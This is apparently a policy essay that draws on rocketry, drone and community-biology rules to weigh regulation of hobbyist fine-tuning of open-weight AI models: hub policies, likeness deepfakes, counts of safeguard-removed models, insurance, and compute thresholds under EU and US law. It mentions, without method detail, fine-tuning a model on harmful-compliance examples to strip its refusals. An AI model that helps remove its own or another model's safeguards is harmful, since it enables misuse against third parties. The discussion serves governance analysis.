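These restrictions may reduce the number of home-built drones, but they don't distinguish between careful and reckless builders. Both pay the same tariff, and neither has to learn anything or pass an inspection to get a part. By contrast, a rocket dealer who asks for a certificate gives the flyer a reason to become safer.

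Fine-tuning also needs hardware, and the closest equivalent to a drone motor is a gaming graphics card. But millions of people buy these cards to play games, and one card can train adapters for years. A shop has no practical way to tell which buyers will use a card to remove a model's safeguards.

### Hugging Face as a supplier

A fine-tuner also needs the model file. The developer decides what the model can do and whether to release it. A hub such as Hugging Face then decides whether to host the file and anything hobbyists make from it.

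Hugging Face's content policy bans, among other things, illegal material, sexual content involving children and sexual content made without the consent of the people shown. Users can report a model, and the company can restrict or remove it. The company also scans uploaded files for malicious code to protect people who download them, but the scan doesn't assess how someone could use a model to harm others.

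Makers can also "gate" a model, which requires people to give their contact details and accept terms before they download it. Some makers approve each request by hand, and others let the site do it automatically. Gating is the hub's closest equivalent to a DNA company's customer check, and it has a similar weakness, because a name and an email address are easy to invent. It is also less durable, because one approved person can publish an exact copy elsewhere for others to download without passing the original gate.

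Hugging Face doesn't take a model down just because someone has removed its safeguards. A ban on such models would be unpopular, since many members of r/LocalLLaMA want them for fiction and private use. It would also be hard to apply, because a maker can weaken a model's refusals by accident.

### Civitai and the payment companies

Civitai, a hub for image-generation models, is an example of a supplier that came under pressure from its own suppliers. Its users share small adapters that let an image model reproduce a style, an object or a particular person's face. Misuse of a person's likeness is a clear case of a harm that a hobbyist adds, because the original model may be unable to depict that person.

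*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found almost 35,000 downloadable models for making images of identifiable people, most of them on Civitai. The models had been downloaded nearly 15 million times since late 2022, though one person can download many models. Women were the subjects of 96 percent, from international celebrities to people with small followings on social media. Many of the models' descriptions and tags made a sexual purpose clear, though a download doesn't prove that anyone made a sexual image.

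Civitai prohibited sexual images of real people but hosted models that could produce them. In April 2025 it tightened its rules on extreme content under pressure from payment companies. The next month its card processor stopped serving the site anyway. Within days Civitai banned all models made to depict real people, including harmless ones. It said prospective payment partners required the change, and it also cited new laws in the United States and Europe.

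The payment companies succeeded because Civitai needed card payments every day, much as a rocketeer needs motors. They could put the same pressure on any hub that depends on subscriptions, but not on someone who gives files away through a torrent. Payment companies also aren't accountable to hobbyists or the public, and their power to force out deepfakes lets them force out lawful erotic art too.

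In July 2025, soon after the ban, the news site 404 Media found more than 5,000 of the banned models on Hugging Face, where users had uploaded them to preserve them. That is about a seventh of the number Hawkins and colleagues had counted, although the two counts used different methods. The ban still removed the models from the site where a casual user was most likely to find them, and many may not have resurfaced in public.

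### What closing three accounts would achieve

Language models with their safeguards removed also have a supply chain. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 such models that appeared on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026. It also counted 8,164 repackaged copies, which other users had compressed or converted to run more easily on home computers. Three accounts had made 52 percent of the copies.

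Three accounts made about 52 percent of the 8,164 copies. If Hugging Face deleted everything those accounts had copied, about 3,900 copies would remain, and the average for the 3,471 originals would fall from 2.35 copies each to about 1.13. Beginners would find fewer versions ready to run, but the originals would stay online and people would keep the files they had already downloaded. Anyone with an original or a saved copy could upload a replacement, so the reduction might not last.

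The average also does not show how the loss would be spread, since some originals might lose every copy while others kept several. 10a Labs used an AI model to classify the pages and did not check its accuracy against human judgements. It also counted pages instead of downloads, so the three accounts could supply much more or much less than half of what people use.

Closing accounts would be more effective if it happened early. A hub that held new models for review could stop the first copies from spreading. Deleting a popular model a year later mostly inconveniences people who have not yet downloaded it. Volunteers could not review every upload before release, which is a reason to consider controls further up the supply chain.

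### Testing developers' releases instead of policing hobbyists

Motor certification suggests that regulation should focus mainly on the developer's model. A few dozen organisations release capable open-weight models, while thousands of people alter them. The developer also supplies most of a model's knowledge, and if a model fails a test before release, its weights can still be kept private. If the test worked, hobbyists could be left largely alone, like a parent who buys a small rocket motor in a toy shop.

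Rocketry is also a precedent for having independent bodies do the testing. The two associations test motors they don't manufacture, on behalf of people who will stand near the motors. Developers of open models mostly choose and run their own tests, or invite partners to do so. An independent tester would have less reason to pass a weak product, though it would still need funding and access to the model before release.

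There are serious objections to testing open-weight models the way rocket motors are tested. A tester fires a motor in the condition in which the customer will use it, whereas people download an open-weight model partly to change it. A useful test would therefore have to include deliberately retraining the model for harmful purposes, as OpenAI's researchers did with gpt-oss. Even then, testers can try only the methods they know, and someone may find a better one after release.

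A static test also checks whether a motor malfunctions, for example by bursting, but a model can help a criminal break into a network while working as advertised. Someone testing a model would have to judge how much ability is too much, and there is no agreed limit comparable to a motor's thrust rating. People who disagree about marginal risk would also disagree about where to set that limit.

Dealers, launch officers and insurers all turn away uncertified rocket motors. Large hubs could likewise refuse to host a major new model without an independent test report, and its developer would lose publicity and convenience. But the developer could still publish the weights on its own site or through a hub in another country, and the model would run just as well. Certification would work best on companies that care about their reputations and customers, which are already the most likely to test.

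Rocketry, too, combines product testing with supervision of hobbyists. It leaves buyers of small motors almost unsupervised, but it certifies buyers of large ones and inspects their rockets. Motor certification therefore doesn't justify ignoring hobbyists who use large motors.

On balance, the precedent supports testing developers' releases first for dangers that come from the knowledge in a model, such as help with biological weapons or hacking. Policing thousands of hobbyists after such a release would cost more and achieve less. For likeness models, however, the hub that receives an adapter has the first real chance to refuse it. A test of the original image model could show how readily it produces sexual images, but it couldn't detect a neighbour's face that somebody adds six months later.

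## Insurance, sites and legal exemptions for members

Members of hobby associations follow the rules partly because the association gives them things they would struggle to get alone, such as insurance, a field to fly from, a laboratory bench or lighter treatment under the law. Most associations sell nothing dangerous, so they cannot enforce a rule by refusing a sale, as suppliers can, and a member who dislikes the rules can resign.

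### Club goods and Ostrom's principles

Economists call these benefits club goods. James Buchanan set out the theory in *An Economic Theory of Clubs* (1965). Many people can share a club good at once, as they share a swimming pool, but the club can keep out anyone who doesn't pay or follow its rules. A published safety code isn't a club good, because anyone can read it without joining.

A rough calculation shows which rules a club can enforce by threatening to expel members. If membership is worth $500 a year to a flyer, and the club catches and expels one rule-breaker in ten, breaking a rule costs her $50 on average. The threat alone will make her follow any rule she would pay less than $50 to avoid. The club can strengthen the threat by offering members more benefits or by monitoring them more closely. Real clubs can manage with weaker threats because people also follow rules out of habit,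 friendship and fear of getting hurt.

Elinor Ostrom's principles help explain how groups sustain such benefits. Besides clear membership, accountable monitors and penalties that start small, Garrido-Merchán lists five other principles that Ostrom found in long-lasting arrangements. Members who take from the shared resource also contribute to it, and they can help change the rules. Governments accept the group's right to organise itself. The group has inexpensive ways to settle disputes and, in large systems, local groups work within larger ones.

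Small penalties matter because associations are reluctant to use large ones, as the chemical industry's association was to expel members under Responsible Care.

### Liability insurance and the landowner

A high-power rocket needs a large field, which usually belongs to someone else. According to NAR's *Insurance*, the owner is likely to be a school system, parks department or private landowner that requires insurance before allowing a launch.

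Membership in the National Association of Rocketry (NAR) includes liability cover of up to $5 million per accident. Members pay the first $1,000 of their first claim in a year and the first $5,000 of any later claim that year. A club can also give the landowner a certificate that adds them to the policy, so the insurer defends them if someone injured in an accident on the land sues. NAR's *Insurance Questions* describes this certificate as the way to convince "Farmer Brown" that the insurance is real.

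The policy doesn't cover business flights, activities that involve alcohol, or flights that break the association's safety codes, including any flight with an uncertified motor. If a rocket does $20,000 of damage to a stranger's roof, a flyer who followed the code pays $1,000. A flyer who launched a model rocket in a 25 mph wind, above the code's 20 mph limit, may have to pay the full $20,000. Exact limits are useful to insurers as well as safety officers, because a wind reading is easier to check than whether a flyer was careful.

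The Tripoli Rocketry Association has similar cover, with a limit of $3 million per accident and a $2,500 charge to the member for property damage. Its *Member Insurance* explains that uninsured adults can't fly even a small model rocket at its launches, and that organisers who let them fly may be liable for an accident. The Canadian Association of Rocketry (CAR/ACF) warns that the whole launch loses its cover if a non-member flies. This gives everyone at the field a reason to check membership cards, so the group gets the kind of monitoring Ostrom described with almost no effort or expense.

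Model flying works similarly. The Academy of Model Aeronautics (AMA) offers adults $2.5 million of liability cover and access to its flying sites for $89 a year in 2026 (*Join today and enjoy these great benefits*). According to the AMA, new pilots in its introductory programme agree to lose cover for any damage they cause by breaking the safety code. Clubs can buy extra protection for a site owner, worth $2.5 million per accident and $5 million a year for each site (AMA, 2017).

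Because that yearly limit applies to each site separately, an accident at one club doesn't reduce the protection for another club's landowner. The rocketry association, by contrast, has an overall limit of $6 million. One claim for the full $5 million would leave $1 million for everyone else on the policy, so members have a reason to care how people in other states fly.

These documents show the incentives but not how many accidents they prevent. An insurer examines a flyer's conduct only after an accident, so someone who breaks the safety code but causes no accident keeps her insurance. The threat of losing the site is probably a stronger incentive, because it affects the whole club and doesn't depend on a claim. Tripoli warns that breaking FAA rules can lead to a club losing its launch site.

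Refusing to pay for reckless flights may also leave injured bystanders unable to recover much money, although this is the kind of accident for which they most need an insurer.

### Benches, rent and universities in DIY biology

A community lab offers benches, shared equipment, training and experienced people to ask. In Britain it can also give members a legal place to work with genetically modified organisms, because premises need formal approval for that work. Eireiner found that in 2022 only two British community labs, in London and Cambridge, had this approval.

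Labs pay their bills mainly with membership fees, courses and small grants. Start-ups often pay a higher membership rate, which helps with the rent, but they can take up the time of the volunteers who run the lab. One British organiser said they often spent their free time helping these companies with their projects. Most organisers have day jobs and do the paperwork, maintenance and recruitment in the evenings.

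The labs also depend on universities, though they want independence from them. University-trained biologists teach newcomers, and researchers from the University of Edinburgh founded that city's public lab, ASCUS. Community spaces can also help university researchers keep ownership of their inventions. A group of Canadian graduate students developed a robot at a community makerspace because their university would have claimed a share of the invention if they had built it in their supervisor's laboratory.

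The pandemic cut labs' income from both fees and workshops. In Britain, membership fell sharply, which left labs short of volunteers too, and some labs faced higher rents or had to move. Canadian labs coped better, and several had begun to regain members by the summer of 2022.

Lack of money probably contributed to the small number of British labs, but it doesn't explain every closure. Organisers could only guess at the causes, and some thought the craze had passed. MadLab in Manchester gave up biology because its organisers found other opportunities.

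A lab's finances affect how well it can enforce its rules. A lab that is behind on its rent has a reason to overlook a paying member's bad habits. If it closes, it can no longer supervise its members, some of whom may carry on at home. One Canadian organiser told Eireiner that they might never have needed to start a shared lab if they'd had a house big enough for their own.

Help from other people may be harder to replace than a lab bench. Another Canadian thought nobody could succeed at DIY biology without joining the community. But the company Amino Labs markets its kits as a replacement for skilled mentors, and if such kits work well, beginners will have less reason to join a lab.

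### The drone exemption from 1981 to 2018

American model flyers have had a further incentive to follow an association's rules, because doing so has exempted them from some federal ones. This arrangement began with a single page of advice, the FAA's *Model Aircraft Operating Standards* (1981). The FAA asked flyers to stay away from schools and hospitals, to test a new aircraft before flying it in front of spectators, and to keep below 400 feet. Compliance was voluntary, and the page didn't mention any association.

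In 2012 Congress turned the advice into a legal exemption. Section 336 of that year's aviation law barred the FAA from making any rule about a model aircraft that met five conditions. The flyer had to fly for recreation, follow a community's safety guidelines within a nationwide association's programme, give way to crewed aircraft, and notify any airport within five miles. The aircraft generally had to weigh no more than 55 pounds. The FAA could still take action against anyone who endangered other aircraft. Few laws have so strongly backed Ostrom's principle that governments should accept a group's right to organise itself.

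In *John A. Taylor v. Federal Aviation Administration*, the federal appeals judge Garland (2018) called this a "safe harbor", a set of conditions that protects anyone who meets them from a rule or penalty. It became more valuable in 2016, when the FAA introduced its rules for small drones, including pilot certification. Hobbyists were exempt from the new rules only if they met all five conditions.

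Congress had written the exemption for a fairly small group of people who built and flew model aircraft. But by 2017, Americans were flying an estimated 1.1 million small drones for recreation. In 2018 the law firm Wiley observed in *House Passes FAA Reauthorization Bill* that many new flyers assumed they were exempt without following the Academy of Model Aeronautics' procedures, the safety rules that came with the exemption.

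The exemption also blocked rules that the FAA wanted to apply to everyone. In 2017 a court struck down the agency's registration requirement for hobbyists in the safe harbour, and Congress had to restore the requirement later that year. In a 2018 speech, *A Success Story in the Making*, the FAA's head complained that the law also prevented the agency from requiring Remote ID, a radio signal that broadcasts a drone's identity and position. Security agencies wanted the signal because they couldn't tell a lost hobbyist from an attacker.

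At a House roundtable that July, an FAA official said the exemption was ambiguous and had led people to break the rules. A congressman asked whether anyone present opposed changing it, and nobody raised a hand. But the Eno Center for Transportation's *House Subcommittee Roundtable Agrees on Expanding FAA’s Authority to Regulate Drones* (2018) lists speakers from government and industry and none from a model-flying association.

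Argenio, in *FAA Misrepresents the Facts About 336 at the House July 11, 2018*, gave the modellers' answer that the authorities don't need a radio signal to identify people who fly only aircraft they can see, because anyone who spots the aircraft can also see its pilot. This argument is good for an open club field but weaker for a flyer hidden among buildings, and it doesn't deal with newcomers who ignored the guidelines.

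The House approved the wider aviation bill containing the repeal by 398 votes to 23 in September 2018, and the Senate passed it in October. Members of the Academy of Model Aeronautics lost freedoms partly because of people who had never joined. *Senate poised to repeal model aircraft protections*, by the pilots' association AOPA, reports that the academy campaigned against the repeal until the end. The academy objected especially to a new 400-foot ceiling, which it said would end kinds of flying that its members had done safely for decades.

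| Subject | 1981 advice | 2012 law | Present exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal effect | None, because compliance was voluntary | Barred new FAA rules for flyers who met its conditions | Lets flyers who meet its conditions fly without FAA certification |
| Association guidelines | Not mentioned | Flyers had to follow those of a nationwide association | Flyers must follow those of an association that the FAA recognises |
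| Height | 400 feet | No fixed limit | Usually 400 feet, with exceptions at approved sites |
| Airports | Notify the airport within 3 miles | Notify the airport within 5 miles | Get permission before flying in controlled airspace |
| Safety test | None | None | Compulsory |
| Later FAA rules | Possible | Barred, except for action against dangerous flying | Allowed if they apply to drones generally, such as Remote ID |

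### How the FAA recognises an association

The present exception still gives associations a role, but the FAA now decides which ones qualify. The FAA recognises four as community-based organizations (CBOs), including the Academy of Model Aeronautics. According to the FAA, a CBO must be a tax-exempt non-profit whose mission is to further model aviation. It must also publish comprehensive safety guidelines, support local clubs and help them develop flying sites.

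These criteria keep out groups that merely want the legal status. A school, for example, may not qualify because its main purpose is education, although its pupils can fly under another organisation's guidelines. The FAA withdraws its recognition if a CBO changes its guidelines without consulting the agency or stops meeting the criteria, and doesn't correct the problem. In Ostrom's terms, the government monitors the association, which in turn monitors its flyers.

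Congress required recognition in 2018, but the FAA didn't publish the application process until October 2022, as AOPA's *Model aircraft leaders welcome potential FAA recognition* reports. By then the guidance had grown from one page to twenty. The Academy of Model Aeronautics, which announced that it would be the first to apply, was relieved to find nothing prohibitive in it.

A flyer can follow a CBO's guidelines without joining, so the exception is not a club good, and the CBO can't expel a careless non-member from it. But flyers using the exception may do only the kinds of flying their chosen guidelines address, so someone whose guidelines don't mention night flying may not fly at night under it.

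CBOs have more to offer on flying sites. They can apply for fixed sites, where the FAA may allow flights above 400 feet, and for areas where drones can fly without Remote ID. A recreational drone heavier than 55 pounds can fly only at a fixed site and under a CBO's approved guidelines. Flyers who want these privileges have a practical reason to deal with a club, but someone with a small drone and a quiet field can manage without one.

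### What a fine-tuners' association could offer

Someone who fine-tunes models on a home computer is closer to a flyer who has a quiet field to use. They don't need insurance to satisfy a landowner, so an association would have to give them some other reason to join.

An association could offer its members computing time. If 1,000 members each paid $89 a year and a data-centre GPU cost $2.50 an hour, their dues could buy 35,600 hours, or about 36 hours each. But anyone could rent 36 hours for the same money without joining. A pool would mainly help someone who occasionally needed 1,000 hours to adapt a large model and could wait for a turn. Hobbyists who are happy with models that fit on a gaming card wouldn't need it. The pool would be more attractive if a company donated hardware or gave the association a discount.

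Members who pool money for insurance each get more coverage than they could afford alone. A rocketeer can't save $5 million in case of an accident, but thousands can share the cost of a policy because few will make a claim in any one year.

Insurance and a legal defence fund would mostly interest people who publish models, since someone who keeps a model private and uses it harmlessly gives nobody a reason to sue. Someone who publishes an image adapter that reproduces a neighbour's face could face a claim. The maker of a language model that gives someone dangerous advice could also face one, though this is less predictable.

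An insurer would find a published model harder to cover than a rocket. A rocket accident is usually a single event at a known place and time, while copies of a model could lead to thousands of claims under one policy. The insurer might also be unable to tell whether the hobbyist's changes or the developer's original model caused the harm. It would probably refuse to cover deliberate harm, and would have to decide whether removing safeguards on purpose counted as deliberate harm.

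The insurer could still adopt rocketry's safety-code exclusion. For example, a policy might pay only if the maker had published refusal rates for both the original and the changed model. If the insurer kept copies of both models, it could rerun the refusal tests years later, which isn't possible with a rocket flight.

A model hub could also create demand for insurance, as landowners do in rocketry. If Hugging Face required insurance before hosting models trained on hacking data, their makers would need an association that could provide it. Hugging Face has little reason to do this unless it expects lawsuits over the models it hosts. Makers could also switch to a site that doesn't require insurance, and they would have more alternatives than rocket flyers, who need a large field nearby.

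Early access to a developer's new model would appeal to the keenest members, but that benefit would end when the model was released. Of all these benefits, a private hobbyist would probably miss only the extra computing time, and only for a large project.

### AI insurance and safe harbours in 2026

The AI insurance available in 2026 is mainly for businesses. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, ties insurance for AI agents to an audit against its own standard, much as the rocketry associations tie theirs to a safety code. Other insurers are trying to avoid the risk. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses for general business liability policies that exclude harm arising from generative AI.

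Researchers have some protection when they test closed models. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposed that AI companies promise not to sue or ban people who look for faults in good faith. In January 2026, HackerOne, a company that connects businesses with security researchers, published a standard version of this promise for companies to adopt. The promise is valuable because researchers need an account with the company and must accept its terms. Someone who tests an open-weight model at home needs no account, so the developer has much less protection to offer.

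Texas's AI statute, in force since January 1, 2026, prohibits developing or deploying AI for certain harmful purposes, such as intentionally encouraging self-harm. It includes a safe harbour for defendants who discover a violation through testing, including deliberate attempts to make the system misbehave. The safe harbour also covers those who discover a violation through an internal review while substantially following a recognised risk-management framework. An association could help hobbyists carry out and record such tests. But a hobbyist with no harmful intention is unlikely to break these prohibitions, so the protection is a weak reason to join.

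A legal exemption attracts people only if it frees them from a burden. In the United States, drone flyers generally need a pilot certificate unless they qualify for the recreational exception, but hobbyists need no licence to fine-tune a model. Legislators who wanted to reward good practice with an exemption would first have to impose a duty on everyone else, and they would struggle to enforce it against people who train models privately.

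The drone exemption suggests that any similar exemption for open-weight models should depend on something outsiders can check, such as published test results for a particular model file. Newcomers could claim to follow an association's drone guidelines without having read them. A model maker's claim to have published test results would be harder to fake, because anyone could look for them. The regulator would also need to be ready before the law took effect. A delay like the FAA's four years in setting up recognition would be far too long for open-weight models, which now match the best closed models within months.

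## Rules that tighten as power rises

The drone exemption applied to flyers who followed an association's guidelines. Other rules exempt people because their projects are small, whether or not they follow such guidelines. A parent and child can launch a paper rocket in a park without telling the federal government, while someone planning a very large rocket may have to send the FAA details of its structure, motors and electronics 45 days ahead. Such rules spare beginners the paperwork and let officials concentrate on the few projects that could do serious damage. They work only if their thresholds are based on something that rises with the danger.

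### The 1962 line between model rockets and metal ones

The FAA needed two attempts to regulate amateur rockets. Civil aviation groups supported its first proposal, in February 1961, but most rocket enthusiasts opposed it loudly. An agency spokesperson replied that a well-meaning youngster could hit an airliner with a rocket, and people who wanted to experiment should go to a military base and work under experts. After reading the public comments, the FAA decided it needed an entirely new rule and withdrew the proposal.

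The second proposal, in June 1962, exempted model rockets that weighed a pound or less, used a premixed propellant and were made of paper, wood or light plastic. The FAA said these posed no real hazard to aircraft. The proposed rule applied to metal rockets with more powerful home-made fuel, which needed more space and expert supervision. Once the rule took effect in March 1963, anyone launching such a rocket had to notify the nearest air traffic control facility one to two days beforehand.

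An official could check a rocket's weight, material and fuel by weighing and inspecting it, and each was somewhat related to the harm it could cause. A light paper tube does less damage to an aircraft than a heavy metal one, and factory-mixed propellant is less likely to explode than home-made fuel. These limits also encouraged flyers to choose safer rockets, since a teenager who gave up metal and home-made fuel avoided the new restrictions.

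### How the fire codes became state law

The National Fire Protection Association (NFPA) has two codes that deal with hazards on the ground, NFPA 1122 for model rockets and NFPA 1127 for high-power ones. The NFPA is a private body, so its codes have no legal force until a state or city adopts them. According to the National Association of Rocketry's *Laws & Regulations*, both rocketry associations belong to the NFPA and help write the two codes.

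Most states adopted the rocketry codes, NFPA 1122 and 1127, as part of a general fire code. Pennsylvania is an exception because it adopted the two codes by name. The four states missing from the association's list are Arizona, California, New York and Oregon, and at least three of them have their own rocketry laws. Local governments can also add restrictions.

The rocketry association's safety codes closely follow the National Fire Protection Association's fire codes, so a flyer who breaks a club rule may also break state law. But a club can also show a doubtful fire marshal that the hobby has a recognised national code. The fire association keeps the text up to date and has published a new edition of the model rocket code, *NFPA 1122 Code for Model Rocketry* (2026).

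Hobbyists who help write their own rules may make them too lenient. The National Association of Rocketry itself describes the federal rules as "fairly liberal", and credits decades of work by the association and manufacturers for this. For example, buyers of high-power motors no longer need a federal explosives permit, a change the two associations won in court. But fire officials and regulators also had a say in these rules, and a committee without hobbyists would have known less about how rockets fail.

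### Motor letters and federal classes

Rocketeers class motors by total impulse, using letters, and each letter has twice the upper limit of the one before. If A is letter 1, B is letter 2 and so on, the upper limit of the *n*th letter is 1.25 × 2ⁿ newton-seconds.

| Letter | *n* | Upper limit (newton-seconds) | What the limit marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2.5 | A small beginner's motor |
| G | 7 | 160 | The largest motor a flyer can buy without certification |
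| H | 8 | 320 | The same figure as the limit on a model rocket's combined motors |
| I | 9 | 640 | The top of Level 1 certification |
| L | 12 | 5,120 | The top of Level 2 |
| O | 15 | 40,960 | The top of Level 3, and of federal Class 2 |

An O motor can therefore have 256 times the impulse of the largest G, and one G motor may have almost twice the impulse of another. Under the fire codes, a rocket also counts as high-power if it weighs more than 1,500 grams at lift-off or has a motor whose average thrust exceeds 80 newtons, whatever its total impulse.

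Federal law now divides amateur rockets into three classes, set out in *Moored Balloons, Kites, Amateur Rockets, and Unmanned Free Balloons*, part of the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations.

| | Class 1: model rocket | Class 2: high-power rocket | Class 3: advanced high-power rocket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propellant | Up to 125 grams, slow-burning | No separate limit | No separate limit |
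| Construction | Paper, wood or breakable plastic, with no substantial metal parts | Any | Any |
| Weight | Up to 1,500 grams | No limit | No limit |
| Total impulse | No separate limit | Up to 40,960 newton-seconds | Above 40,960 newton-seconds |
| Notice to air traffic control | None | One to three days before launch | One to three days before launch |
| Details 45 days ahead, if the flight needs FAA permission | None | Number of rockets, type of fuel, launcher, recovery system, site and expected altitude | All of these, plus range, stability, major systems, likely impact areas and plans for a mishap |

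Anyone launching an amateur rocket must avoid creating a hazard. Class 2 and Class 3 flyers must also keep their rockets out of clouds and away from people and property unconnected with the launch. The required distance is 1,500 feet or a quarter of the expected altitude, whichever is greater. A rocket expected to reach 4,000 feet needs 1,500 feet of clearance, while one expected to reach 20,000 feet needs 5,000. The rule therefore tightens within each class as expected altitude rises, without a separate class for every altitude.

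### Drone weights and biosafety levels

Drone rules mostly set their thresholds by weight. The 2016 rule on non-recreational flying covers drones under 55 pounds. The FAA also describes a "micro" category for drones under 4.4 pounds made of materials that break or give way on impact. Recreational flyers must register a drone only if it weighs more than 0.55 pounds.

At a given speed, a drone's kinetic energy is proportional to its weight. At 45 miles an hour, a 55-pound drone has about 5,000 joules, a 4.4-pound one about 400, and a 0.55-pound one about 50. Weight is a good guide to how badly a drone could injure someone, but the chance of it meeting an aircraft depends instead on where someone flies it, so the limits on height and controlled airspace apply to light drones too.

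Biologists can't rely on a single quantity to judge risk, because an invisible drop containing Ebola virus can kill while a litre of baker's yeast is harmless. American laboratories use four biosafety levels, based on the organism and the planned work. Most community labs are limited to Level 1. Level 2 covers moderate hazards such as salmonella, Level 3 covers germs that can cause serious disease when inhaled, such as tuberculosis, and Level 4 covers the most dangerous viruses. The precautions increase from an ordinary bench and handwashing at Level 1 to sealed cabinets or full-body suits with their own air supply at Level 4.

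Someone with training has to judge which biosafety level an experiment needs, and changing an organism can change that level. The number of DNA letters changed is a poor guide to the risk, because one added toxin gene matters more than a hundred harmless edits.

### The European one-third test

AI laws use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, roughly as rocketry rules use impulse. The European Union's AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model, normally its developer, to document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. If training took more than 10²⁵ operations, the law presumes that the model is among the most advanced and poses "systemic risk". Its provider must then also assess and reduce large-scale dangers.

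The Act doesn't specify when a person who modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the new version. Under the European Commission's guidelines (2025), this happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of such a change is whether the modification used more than a third of the compute that trained the original.

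A hobbyist can work out where she stands with a common estimate:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Suppose a developer trains a model with 8 billion parameters, or weights, on 15 trillion tokens, and a hobbyist then fine-tunes it on 10 million tokens.

- Original training: 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ operations
- One-third line: 2.4 × 10²³ operations
- Her tuning: 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (10 × 10⁶) = 4.8 × 10¹⁷ operations

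She falls short of the line by a factor of 500,000. Training a LoRA adapter would put her slightly further below it, because the computer skips some calculations for the unchanged weights. At a sustained 100 trillion operations per second, a plausible speed for a top gaming card, her run would take about 80 minutes, and reaching the line would take about 76 years. Nobody has to inspect home computers to enforce this rule, because they are too slow for their owners to break it.

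If she didn't know the original compute and couldn't estimate it, the threshold would be fixed at a third of 10²³ operations for a model without systemic risk, or a third of 10²⁵ for a model with it. Even the lower threshold is about 70,000 times her total.

The guidelines aren't legally binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the European Commission bases its enforcement on them. In its *General FAQ*, the Commission expects most fine-tuning to fall below the threshold and limits a modifier's documentation to the modification. A hobbyist may also have a defence because the Act covers models supplied "in the course of a commercial activity", even free of charge. Giving away a horror-fiction model for fun may not count as commercial activity.

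The Commission chose a relative line so that it would treat large and small models equally. The number of parameters appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels out, so only the amount of training text matters. One model in the guidelines has 600 million parameters and was trained on 36 trillion tokens, so a modifier could add 12 trillion tokens before reaching the line. Another has 2.5 billion parameters but was trained on 12 trillion tokens, so a modifier could add only 4 trillion. The smaller model's allowance is three times as large because its developer trained it on more text, which has little to do with the danger of changing it.

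The European Commission concedes that few modifications may meet its criterion now. It describes the criterion as forward-looking and may change it as people use more compute to modify models.

### The American state thresholds

California's law on advanced AI starts at 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European line for systemic risk. The count includes any later fine-tuning that a developer applies to an earlier model. A hobbyist who slightly alters an enormous open model is not covered, because the law applies to a person who has themselves used, or intends to use, that much compute on the model, according to the text in AGORA, an archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The heaviest duties apply only to developers whose annual revenue, combined with their affiliates', exceeds $500 million.

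New York's original law covered models that exceeded 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million in compute. It also covered models made by distillation, in which a developer trains one model on a stronger model's outputs. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the amended version dropped the cost requirement and the distillation provision and adopted California's thresholds. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) reports that Illinois adopted the same two thresholds in July 2026 and will require large developers to hire independent auditors from 2028. Connecticut uses them in its whistleblower protections.

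An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have set a separate threshold for people who modify models. The threshold was 3 × 10²⁵ operations spent on fine-tuning a model the bill already covered, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The governor vetoed the bill in 2024. The hobbyist's 4.8 × 10¹⁷ operations fall far below all these thresholds.

| Threshold | Operations | How many times larger than the hobbyist's run |
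|---|---|---|
| EU, one-third test for her model | 2.4 × 10²³ | 500,000 |
| SB 1047, fine-tuning a covered model (vetoed) | 3 × 10²⁵ | About 60 million |
| California, New York and Illinois | 10²⁶ | About 200 million |

The state laws will cover more developers as training runs grow. Crowell's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that a handful of models exceed 10²⁶ operations today, and cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. Even with that growth, the laws would still not cover a person with a gaming card. President Trump's June 2026 order on advanced AI set no compute threshold and left the director of the National Security Agency to decide which models its voluntary scheme covers.

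Chae and colleagues see a gap in laws aimed at the most advanced models, which do little about what people do to open models after release. California's legislators wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies, but also found that models behind the frontier might pose catastrophic risks in future and need further legislation. The state's technology department must recommend any changes to the definitions by January 1, 2027, and every year after.

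### Why impulse is a better measure than tuning compute

Without gravity and air resistance, a motor's total impulse would equal the momentum it gives the rocket. A G motor with 160 newton-seconds of impulse could bring a 1.5-kilogram rocket to about 107 metres per second, or 240 miles an hour. Doubling the impulse would double the same rocket's speed and quadruple its kinetic energy. Flyers usually put larger motors in heavier rockets, so in practice the energy rises less steeply.

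Impulse also tracks the fire hazard, because more impulse takes more propellant. If a typical hobby motor expels its exhaust at about 2,000 metres per second, 125 grams of propellant gives about 250 newton-seconds. Better design can raise that somewhat, but not enough to get an O motor's impulse from a model rocket's fuel. Impulse is an imperfect measure of danger, since a heavy rocket with a modest motor can still kill someone if its parachute fails. The weight limit covers part of that risk.

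The compute used to tune a model has no such connection to harm. The hobbyist's 10 million tokens could be Korean conversation, which would improve the model's Korean, or examples of a model obeying harmful requests, which might remove its safeguards. Both runs would take the same number of operations. Someone could also train a model on trillions of tokens to write better poetry, and cross the European threshold without making the model more dangerous.

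The model she starts from matters far more than the size of her training run. A small change to a model that is good at hacking can give strangers that ability, while a long run on a weak model may accomplish little. The one-third test is partly backwards, because it sets a higher threshold for models that took more compute to train, and those are usually more capable.

Hobbyists can also add abilities with very little training. They can merge two models by averaging their weights, which takes minutes. The Commission counts the compute that trained the original models towards the merged model's total, so it is hard to say how much of it the hobbyist used for the modification. A model trained on a stronger model's answers can pick up some of that model's skill, but the guidelines leave out the compute that trained the stronger model. Software that lets a model search the web or run programs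 can make it more useful to a criminal without changing its weights.

Compute is a better measure for developers. Training a large model from scratch on more text generally gives it more knowledge, and a developer can calculate the compute before starting. But developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same number of operations, whereas a newton-second gives a rocket the same push as it did in 1962. Özcan and colleagues call a model's size a useful but imperfect proxy, and note that some of the ten most downloaded text models on Hugging Face were about 400 times larger than others. A compute threshold is therefore reasonable for deciding which developers should test their models, but it is a poor guide to which hobbyists are dangerous.

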